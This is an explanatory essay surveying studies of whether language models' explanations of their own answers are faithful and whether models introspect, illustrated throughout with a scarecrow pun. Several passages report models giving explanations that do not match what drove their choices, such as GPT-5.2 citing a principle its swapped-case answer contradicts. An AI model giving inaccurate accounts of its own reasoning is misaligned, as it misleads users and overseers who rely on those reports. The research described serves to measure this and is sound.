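Some tests alter the input and check whether the model's answer changes as its explanation implies, so nobody has to make predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes two early versions. In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues inserted random words into the input. Siegel and colleagues later did the same with the word "greyish". In 2024, Parcalabescu and Frank compared the parts of the input that mattered most for a model's answer with those that mattered most for its explanation.

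In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) had models produce explanations that are easy to check. In one example, Llama 2 rejected a biology graduate for a senior software job. The researchers asked it to edit the résumé so that it would accept the candidate, and it changed the degree to computer science. They then showed it the edited résumé in a new conversation, and it accepted the candidate. The conversation has to be new because the earlier request could otherwise lead the model to accept.

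In another test, models listed the words they needed to judge whether a film review was positive. If the list is faithful, the model should no longer be able to judge the review once those words are blacked out. The results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. For film reviews, Llama 2's explanations were most faithful when it edited the review, Mistral's when it listed words, and Falcon 40B's when it blacked out the words itself.

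Madsen and colleagues point out that a failed check is less informative than a successful one, since the model might have given a faithful explanation if the request had been worded differently. But they consider it a serious problem if even one wording produces unfaithful explanations, because ordinary users may not question the explanation they get.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, repeated the editing test on ten open models with between 1 billion and about 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at editing a text so that their own answer changed. Each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

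In one version, the models first named the evidence behind their answer and then edited that evidence. Their edits were smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked, but the edits changed the models' answers less often. Asking a model to identify the pun before explaining its joke might likewise make the explanation more convincing but less faithful.

A model can pass the editing test without knowing anything about itself. Madsen and colleagues accept that if a model imitates people well enough when judging and editing text, its judgements and edits will agree. For example, a researcher could ask a model to change one word of the scarecrow set-up so that the model would no longer write the same punchline. Anyone who understands the pun would replace "scarecrow". If the model did so and then wrote a different ending, it would pass, whether it had originally worked out the pun or recalled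 it.

### A formula for predictive value

Some models are easy to predict without an explanation, so researchers need to compare how well observers predict a model's answers with and without one. Let A₀ be the share of answers that observers predict correctly without the explanation, and A₁ the share they predict correctly with it. The gain from the explanation is A₁ − A₀.

The same gain can represent a small or a large improvement. Observers who go from 50% to 60% get rid of a fifth of their mistakes, while those who go from 85% to 95% get rid of two-thirds. Since accuracy cannot exceed 1, the largest possible gain is 1 − A₀. Dividing the actual gain by the largest possible one gives

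NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this Normalized Simulatability Gain. The score is 1 if the explanation lets observers predict every answer, 0 if it doesn't help, and negative if it makes their predictions worse.

### Results from 18 models

Mayne and colleagues calculated this figure for 18 models released in 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave a company, and explained each answer. Five other models then predicted its answers to similar questions, 7,000 in all, with and without the explanation.

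Every model's explanations helped. The smallest gain was 11%, for the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, and the largest was 36.5%, for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. For that Gemma model, the predictors' accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%:

(81.2 − 70.4) / (100 − 70.4) ≈ 0.365

Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations, but among the commercial models there was no clear trend.

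In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, but that may be too strong for some, because the predictors might have been wrong without reading them too.

In one example, though, GPT-5.2's choices contradicted its explanation. It had to decide whether a vehicle should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both cases.

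The average gain was only 6% on moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on a diabetes task. For all the Gemma 3 models, explanations of moral choices made predictions worse. This matters for jokes because the moral dilemma task was the only one of the seven with no correct answer, and a request for a joke has none either.

Explanations may help predictors for a reason unrelated to how the model reached its answer. When a small change to the question left the model's answer the same, predictors wrongly expected a different answer 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it. A sensible explanation might lead a predictor to discount small changes, even if the model never used the stated reason.

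The models gave the answer and the explanation in random order, so the explanation often came first and may have influenced the answer. The study's gains may therefore not apply to explanations that a model writes after a joke, especially since a joke involves many more choices than a yes-or-no answer.

### Explanations from an outside model

To test whether any good explanation would help as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gains for the three strongest models in each family, with differences calculated before rounding.

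| Family | Gain with own explanation (%) | Gain with outside explanation (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time in the job, while Sonnet cited a combination of low pay, junior rank, age and education. When the researchers changed the case to give her more time in the job and more education, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's new answer when they had read that model's explanation, and got it wrong when they had read the other model's.

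The researchers conclude that models have some privileged access to how they make decisions. A model's own explanations had a small but consistent advantage over an outsider's, even for the Gemma models, which don't write reasoning before they answer. But when an explanation came before the answer, it may have helped produce that answer, which would favor the model's own explanation.

The table also partly supports the sceptic. Explanations written by other models produced about nine-tenths of the gain, although those models had no access to the internal states of the model they were explaining. So most of what makes an explanation useful for prediction can come from the question, the answer and general knowledge.

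### When people make the predictions

All the predictors in that study were language models, and people seem to benefit less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Reading its explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 5% by the formula above, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

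People predicted slightly less accurately with the explanation than without it on one of the seven kinds of follow-up question, and no better on another. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the human results when it says that explanations consistently improve predictions by people and by models. Explanations raised accuracy much more for the two models that made predictions, by about 15 percentage points for the stronger and 30 for the weaker. On the questions that people had also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so models are a poor substitute for human readers here.

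Participants did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question. Some dropped a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and used that comparison to predict what GPT-4 would say about police officers.

After learning that "outstanding in his field" has two meanings, a reader may feel much more confident that they understand the model. These results are a reason to check whether the reader can also predict the model's next joke.

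### The same evidence for opposite answers

Before making predictions, an observer can check whether an explanation supports the model's answer more than the opposite answer. Zhao and Daumé show in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* that it often doesn't. For example, GPT-4 cited a hotel review's very positive language both when it had to explain why the review was genuine and when it had to explain why the same review was fake.

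They measured the problem by comparing a model's confidence in an answer before and after it reads the explanation. If q is the question, a the answer, ¬a the opposite answer and e the explanation, the measure is

C = log [P(a | q, e) / P(¬a | q, e)] − log [P(a | q) / P(¬a | q)]

Suppose a model gives "genuine" a probability of 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the explanation raises the probability to 95%, the odds become 19 to 1 and C is about 1.56. If the probability stays at 80%, C is 0 and the explanation does not support the answer. On hotel and product reviews, Zhao and Daumé found that 62% to 86% of explanations from three fairly small open models (7 billion to 13 billion parameters) were inconsistent.

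A model could have worked out a joke's pun or recalled it. If its explanations mention the double meaning equally often in both cases, that mention is not evidence for either.

### Predicting free text

Observers can't be expected to predict the exact wording of a new joke. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, dealt with a similar problem for news summaries and medical advice. They split each explanation into points and used a model to write new inputs to which those points should apply. Then they counted how many of the points appeared in the new output of the model that had given the explanation.

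For explanations written after the output, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries contained 89% of the expected points, but its medical advice contained 59%. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models describe their behaviour better on tasks that depend on skill than on knowledge. If so, explanations might predict more about jokes that a model composes than about jokes it recalls. But part of the difference between the two scores may come from the instructions, which told the model to keep its explanations of summaries general but to mention particular symptoms and treatments in its medical explanations.

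General explanations are also more likely to match what the model writes next. One of the explanations for summaries was that a summary should include the key event, which nearly every summary does. Similarly, an explanation that a joke has a set-up and a surprising ending would fit almost any joke the model told next. Limpijankit and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict the output without the explanation, so the 89% may partly reflect points that anyone would have expected. The gain formula is useful here because it does not count such points.

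### Objections to these tests

In their position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues object mainly to tests that remove or change words in the input, and they set simulatability aside in a footnote. Several of their objections also apply to prediction tests.

**A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.** A wrong prediction therefore does not prove that the explanation was wrong. To measure the effect of this variation, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer each question many times. An observer who always predicted the most common answer would have reached a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, but the gain from the explanations was only about 35% for each. Random variation explains some of this shortfall but not most of it.

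Random sampling will probably matter more for jokes than for yes-or-no answers, because the model may write a different joke each time. A fully faithful explanation would include this uncertainty, but Mayne and colleagues report that they never saw one that did, even for yes-or-no answers.

Herrewijnen and colleagues note that small changes in wording, even deleting a comma, can affect a model's answer. If the comma changes which joke the model tells, an observer's prediction will be wrong for a reason unrelated to the pun. Mayne and colleagues introduced the task to one model in three ways, varying the role they gave it, such as doctor or specialist, and found gains of 26.3%, 27.4% and 29.9%. This suggests that the average gain is fairly stable, but they did not vary small details such as punctuation.

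**Edited text can be unnatural.** A model may refuse to answer when words are missing, or it may guess from general knowledge. Text written by another model can also contain patterns that affect the result. To avoid these problems, Mayne and colleagues took their altered questions from real records that differed from the original in no more than two features. No comparable collection of joke requests exists, but researchers can still choose natural ones. For example, they can ask about an accountant who won an award instead of blacking out the word for the winner.

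**An explanation can correctly predict what a model will write without giving the real cause.** Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt the assumption, made in many tests, that models which give the same answers reason in the same way. For example, one model can work out the scarecrow joke while another recalls it. Or suppose a model says it tells puns because it finds other jokes vulgar. Observers may correctly predict more puns, even if the real reason is that puns were common in its training data.

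An explanation that names the real cause of a joke should still predict what the model writes when that cause changes, while a false one should eventually lead observers to a wrong prediction. To tell the two apart, researchers have to test a change for which they lead to different predictions, because consistency on other questions is not enough. Zhao and Daumé describe consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not proof of it, and Hong and Roth say that explanations can improve predictions without being faithful.

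### Replacing the scarecrow with an accountant

The numbers in the joke tests below are invented. Suppose a model says it chose "field" for its two meanings. If that is true, the model should be much less likely to write the same punchline after "Why did the accountant win an award?", because accountants don't normally stand in fields.

As with the lifeguard question, a fall in probability alone does not rule out recall. Asking about a haystack as well helps rule it out, because a haystack does stand in a field and the pun still works. The table shows how likely three imaginary models are to write "outstanding in his field", or "its field" for the haystack.

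| How the model produces the joke | Scarecrow | Haystack | Accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the pun | 90% | 70% | 10% |
| Recalls the joke when it sees "scarecrow" | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Recalls the ending when it sees "win an award" | 90% | 85% | 85% |

Replacing the scarecrow with a haystack identifies the model that recalls the joke when it sees "scarecrow", because the punchline disappears even though the double meaning is still available. The model that recalls the ending from "win an award" would pass the haystack test and fail only the accountant test. The explanation correctly predicts all three results only for the model that works out the pun.

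Even this comparison could mislead. A model might have memorised a version of the joke about a cow and adapted it to the haystack. A model that normally works out its puns might still write the punchline for the accountant, because the punchline is also an ordinary compliment that sensibly answers the question. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with several subjects that stand in fields and several that don't.

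### Banning the word "field"

The researchers could also ask for a scarecrow joke that doesn't contain the word "field". If the model wrote the original joke by searching for a word with two meanings, it should search for another, such as "straw" in a joke about a scarecrow who quit after the last straw.

Suppose the model does this in 70 of 100 attempts. In another 20 it writes that the scarecrow was "outstanding in his meadow", and in the remaining 10 it tells a joke without wordplay. The 70 jokes fit its explanation. The 20 about the meadow suggest that it remembered the old joke and swapped one word, because "meadow", unlike "field", doesn't also mean a profession.

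But the model may have recalled the joke about the last straw too. People have made many puns about scarecrows, and a model that can't use the most popular one may recall the next most popular. It would then pass the test 70 times without working out any puns. The researchers should check whether the new jokes already exist online and repeat the test with subjects people rarely joke about. Failure is also hard to interpret, since a model that looks for double meanings may not find another good one.

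The ban puts the word "field" into the request, which might prompt the old joke. As a control, the researchers could ban an unrelated word, such as "bucket", and count how often the model still tells a scarecrow joke with a different double meaning. If that happens in 65 of 100 attempts, the 70 successes are little evidence for the model's explanation.

### Predicting the next joke

In a third test, observers see the original request, the scarecrow joke and a similar new request, such as one for a joke about a tractor. They predict whether the model's next joke will depend on a double meaning. Some observers also see the model's explanation. The researchers should choose requests for which about half of the jokes depend on a double meaning, because otherwise observers could do well by always giving the same answer.

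Suppose observers are right about 60 of 100 jokes without the explanation and 72 with it. The gain is

(72 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 12 / 40 = 30%

Chance limits this figure. If the researchers send each request many times and the more common kind of joke comes up 85% of the time on average, even a perfect observer would predict only 85 of 100 jokes correctly. The highest possible gain would then be (85 − 60) / 40 = 62.5%, and the explanation would have provided about half of it.

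The researchers should also give some observers another model's explanation of the same joke. If those observers are right 70 times, the gain is 25%, so the gain from the model's own explanation is only 5 percentage points larger than the gain from the other model's.

A model that recalls all its jokes could produce the same results. If it says that it looks for words with two meanings, observers will expect a pun whenever the subject offers an obvious one. They will often be right, because the model learned puns that people had already written about those subjects. Their gain could be 30% even though the explanation is false. If the model instead said truthfully, "This is a well-known joke, and I probably repeated it", observers would learn little about whether the next joke was a pun. They might still be right only 60 times, so the faithful explanation would have a gain of zero.

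The solution is to have observers predict something on which the two explanations disagree. For example, they could predict whether the next joke will turn up online in nearly the same words. Suppose that without an explanation they are right about 60 of 100 jokes, and that the model in fact recalls most of them. Observers who read that it works out its puns will expect new jokes and might be right only 30 times, while those who read the truthful explanation might be right 90 times:

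False explanation: (30 − 60) / 40 = −75%

Truthful explanation: (90 − 60) / 40 = 75%

This version can go wrong too, because a web search is an imperfect test of whether the model recalled a joke. It also measures the model's habits over many jokes. A model that usually recalls its jokes may have worked this one out, and its explanation could then be faithful even though it leads observers to predict the next joke wrongly.

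## Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

We can check a model's account of why it told the scarecrow joke by showing a second model the whole conversation and asking it to explain the same choice. If the second model's explanation is just as accurate, the first model's accuracy is no evidence of introspection. Nisbett and Wilson made the same argument about people. We can call this comparison the outside-observer test. Mayne and colleagues ran one version of it when they replaced models' explanations with those of other models.

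A tie doesn't prove that the first model ignored its earlier internal states. It may have used them, while the second model inferred an equally good explanation from the text.

The test works only if researchers score each explanation against a cause they have already established by changing the input, changing the model's internal states or planting the cause in training. A panel asked to pick the more convincing explanation of the scarecrow joke would favor the model that writes better.

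### Guessing the temperature from the text

The test is easiest to apply to Comșa and Shanahan's temperature case. Their most successful prompt asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote, "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan count these answers as introspection, although anyone who read the two sentences could have given them.

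In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) compare the case to a person whose temperature is taken while she sleeps. When she wakes, she reads the thermometer and correctly says she has a fever. This would be introspection under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, which seems wrong.

Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with four newer GPT and Gemini models. They asked for factual sentences, "crazy" sentences or sentences of no specified kind about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), at temperatures from 0 to 2. Every model nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites this as evidence that the reports follow the style of the text and not the actual temperature.

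They also showed each sentence, with the request behind it, to the other models. No model judged its own temperature better than another model did, but none did better than guessing, even though the sentences came only from the two ends of the temperature range. Models that are all guessing will tie whatever information they have, so this comparison provides little evidence about privileged access in general. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that the models could report their temperature at all.

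The same mistake could easily happen with jokes. If a user asks for a surreal joke and then asks why the punchline is so odd, the model may attribute the oddness to a high sampling temperature when the cause was the word "surreal" in the request.

Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which a model's self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. An outsider could find out whether a model prefers puns by asking it for 200 jokes and counting the puns. If the model could report its preference just as reliably in one sentence, its report could still count as introspection, because the outsider's method takes much more computation.

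### Models that predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the outside-observer test on models that have since been replaced, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked each model about an answer it would give, without letting it write that answer or any reasoning. For example, they asked what the second letter of its output would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They also asked whether the next number it wrote in a series would be even, and whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

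Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also fine-tuned a second model, the outsider, on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour.

Llama predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's only 31.8% of the time. In the other direction, GPT-4o predicted itself at 49.4% and Llama predicted GPT-4o at 36.6%. Running the test both ways matters, because one model might be a better predictor in general, or easier to predict. Either of those would raise one of the self-prediction scores and one of the outsiders' scores, so it drops out of the difference between the two averages:

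(48.5 + 49.4) / 2 − (31.8 + 36.6) / 2 ≈ 14.8 percentage points

More examples did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama stopped improving meaningfully after 10,000 examples and levelled off at about 35%.

In another experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it further in self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about its old behaviour.

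Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves. A model would first work out internally what it would write, such as "Fuji", and then read off the second letter. That would explain why the models' predictions failed for longer outputs. Even after training, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review or the length of a reply.

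A one-line joke is between a single word and a story in length. A model might be able to predict that its next joke will be about a scarecrow, since that takes only a few words, but not whether the joke will end in a pun. Even a perfect self-simulation would show only what the model would write, not why it would write it.

One of their experiments came closest to asking a model "What influenced you?" The models had to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%, so Llama no longer had an advantage in predicting itself.

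### Planting a preference

Training can also supply a known cause. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters who each had to make one kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character always chose the option with the higher total:

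ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

Here ωᵢ is the weight of an attribute and oᵢ is how much of it the option has. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. The models' later choices showed that both had learned the weights well. The researchers then asked the models, in new conversations, how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

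The models could not guess the planted preferences from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They also could not look back at their choices, which were in other conversations. The original models, which did not have the planted preferences, served as the outsiders. The table gives the correlation between the weights that models reported and the weights that guided the choices.

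| Whose report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked about the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model with the planted preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the real weights at a correlation of 0.54 (0.54²), and about 55% at 0.74. The training on accurate reports used half of the characters, and the last row shows results for the other half. This training also improved reports of preferences that nobody had planted. For 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

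Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to prefer low ceilings may also have trained it to say that it prefers them, without any introspection. The models also reported standing preferences, and the researchers never asked why a model had just made a particular choice. *Can LLMs Introspect?* adds that an outsider who saw enough of a model's choices could also work out its preference weights, which is how the study measured them.

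### A planted preference for one kind of pun

A version for jokes could use "Why did the coffee file a police report? It got mugged." The joke is a pun on a word with two meanings and is also about a drink.

Researchers would train one copy of a model to prefer puns on words with two meanings over puns on words that sound alike, and another copy of the same model to prefer jokes about food and drink. The training jokes would follow these preferences without stating them. Both copies would then sometimes tell the coffee joke in response to the same request. Each time one did, the researchers would ask it why it had chosen that joke and give it two possible answers, "the kind of pun" and "the subject".

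An outside model would see identical text in both cases. If it picked "the kind of pun" with probability p, its expected accuracy over equal numbers of jokes from the two copies would be

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

The outsider could not do better than 50%, however capable it was. If the copies themselves were right 80% of the time (an invented figure), the extra accuracy would have to come from something not in the text.

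A copy could still score well by repeating the same fact about itself after every joke. To check for this, the researchers could train the first copy to favour double meanings only in jokes about objects, then ask it to explain its jokes about both objects and people. If it gave the same reason for both, it would be describing a general habit instead of explaining the particular joke.

Researchers could use the same method to plant a memory, by training one copy of a model on an unpublished pun until it repeated the pun on request. A second copy, without that training, would write jokes on the same subject until it happened to produce the same words, which would be feasible if the pun was simple enough. Researchers would then ask each copy whether it had recalled the joke or worked it out. An outsider who searched the web would not find the pun and would probably call it new in both cases.

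### Training models to explain their own workings

In the studies above, the known cause was a preference or a pattern of behaviour. Li, Guo and colleagues went further in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025) and trained models to answer questions about a target model's internal states. They got the correct answers from experiments on the target, then trained the target and several other models to give those answers.

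In the first set of questions, the researchers asked what a feature inside Llama-3.1-8B stands for. They inserted the feature into the explainer's input in place of a word and used Neuronpedia's label for it as the correct answer. They also tried whole internal states. These have no labels, so the researchers tested whether another model could use the explainer's description to predict where the state's pattern would be active in a text. The table shows both scores, out of 100.

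| Explainer | Labelled features | Whole internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after extra training to match its internal states to the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training as an explainer | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Two further tests used Qwen3-8B as the target. In one, the researchers gave it a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced part of its internal state with the state from a sentence about Rome. The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change from France, and to what. Qwen's predictions were exactly right 64% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B's 54%.

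The other test is the most relevant to jokes. The researchers added a hint, such as "Hint: B", to multiple-choice questions and recorded the model's answers with and without it. The explainer had to predict what difference the hint made. Qwen was right 83.4% of the time, up from 8.9% before this training, and Llama was right 58.1% of the time. Before the training, Qwen had predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers changed.

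Someone could ask the same kind of question about the scarecrow joke: "Would you have told it if I hadn't mentioned farms?" Researchers could find the true answer by deleting the remark and asking for a joke many times. They could then train the model on thousands of such cases and test it on new ones.

For features, much less training may be enough. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* reports that, without training, models' descriptions of their own internal patterns are sometimes sensible and sometimes entirely made up, and that training an add-on with only a few thousand parameters makes the descriptions more reliable.

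In Li and colleagues' study, every explainer had further training, but the target model did not. A model that "explained itself" was therefore a retrained copy explaining the original.

### Is it self-knowledge or family resemblance?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that Llama did better in Li and colleagues' study because of architecture, not because it has any special way of examining itself. Each model encodes information in its internal states in its own way, so Llama's layers can already process a state taken from Llama, whereas Qwen first has to learn to translate it.

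The paper doesn't test this argument, but the table above supports it. The earlier version of Llama explained the target about as well as the target explained itself. The 70-billion-parameter model did far better once the researchers trained it to match its states to the target's. If the outside observer is a closely related model, the target has no advantage on these questions.

The best reply comes from the hint experiment, where Qwen beat Llama by 25 points even though both explainers received only the same text and had no internal state to translate. Something about being nearly the same model as the target helped Qwen.

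This advantage may again come from self-simulation. A retrained copy of Qwen is almost the same network as Qwen, so it can compute what Qwen would answer without the hint, while Llama can only estimate which questions are hard for Qwen. Llama was the only other model tested, so we can't tell whether a close relative of Qwen would have done as well as the copy, as the earlier Llama did with features.

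*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that a model that simulates itself uses information an outsider lacks, but denies that this is introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own processing as such. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeded a threshold. Even if the message were always right, the program would be no more self-aware than a thermostat. The paper admits that it has no direct test for the stronger ability.

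Its experiments on two other studies also show that outsiders can completely match some apparent self-knowledge. In one of these studies, Ji-An and colleagues had models predict labels calculated from the models' own internal states. The inputs were short statements such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". A simple classifier that saw only the model's initial encoding of the words, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. When the labels were no longer linked to the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label.

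In the other study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the labels described how strongly a model held to a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt gave Rome instead. A classifier given only the encodings of "France" and "Rome" predicted one set of labels for Gemma 3 27B with 57% accuracy and the other with 50%, compared with 48% and 42% for the model itself.

Even if a label is calculated from a model's internal states, anyone may be able to guess it from the text. Suppose researchers measured how active a feature for "field" was during each of a model's jokes and asked the model to report that activity. The model could do well just by guessing from which jokes mention farms.

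These experiments don't refute the findings of Binder, Plunkett or Li and their colleagues, whose studies included their own comparisons with other models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* criticises how people interpret those findings but doesn't show that another model can match the results.

### When a true explanation is all that matters

Most people who ask why a model told a joke need only an accurate explanation, however the model arrived at it. An explanation can be faithful whether the model represented its own processing, simulated itself or reasoned from the text. Similarly, a woman who reads a thermometer can be right about her fever without having special access to her temperature. If another model's explanation is more accurate, the user should prefer it.

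MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* has the similarly practical aim of letting users find out why a model gave an answer by asking it follow-up questions instead of using specialised tools. Training would make the model's replies match what happened inside it. This could work even if *Can LLMs Introspect?* is right that none of it is introspection in the strong sense.

The outside-observer test still matters to these users when the text doesn't show what caused the joke. With the two copies that tell the coffee joke, an outsider who reads one conversation can only guess at the cause. An outsider could learn more by collecting hundreds of jokes or examining the model's internal states, but most users can do neither.

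The comparison also matters because the way a model arrives at its explanations determines when they will be wrong. Suppose a model labels a joke as recalled or original based on how famous the joke is. It will be right about the scarecrow joke, and it may score well on a test made up of popular jokes. But another model could judge fame just as well, and if the two score the same, the first model's explanations may not reflect how it produced the jokes. When the first model repeats an obscure pun from its training data, it will label the pun as original, and a user who trusted its test score would have no reason to doubt the label.
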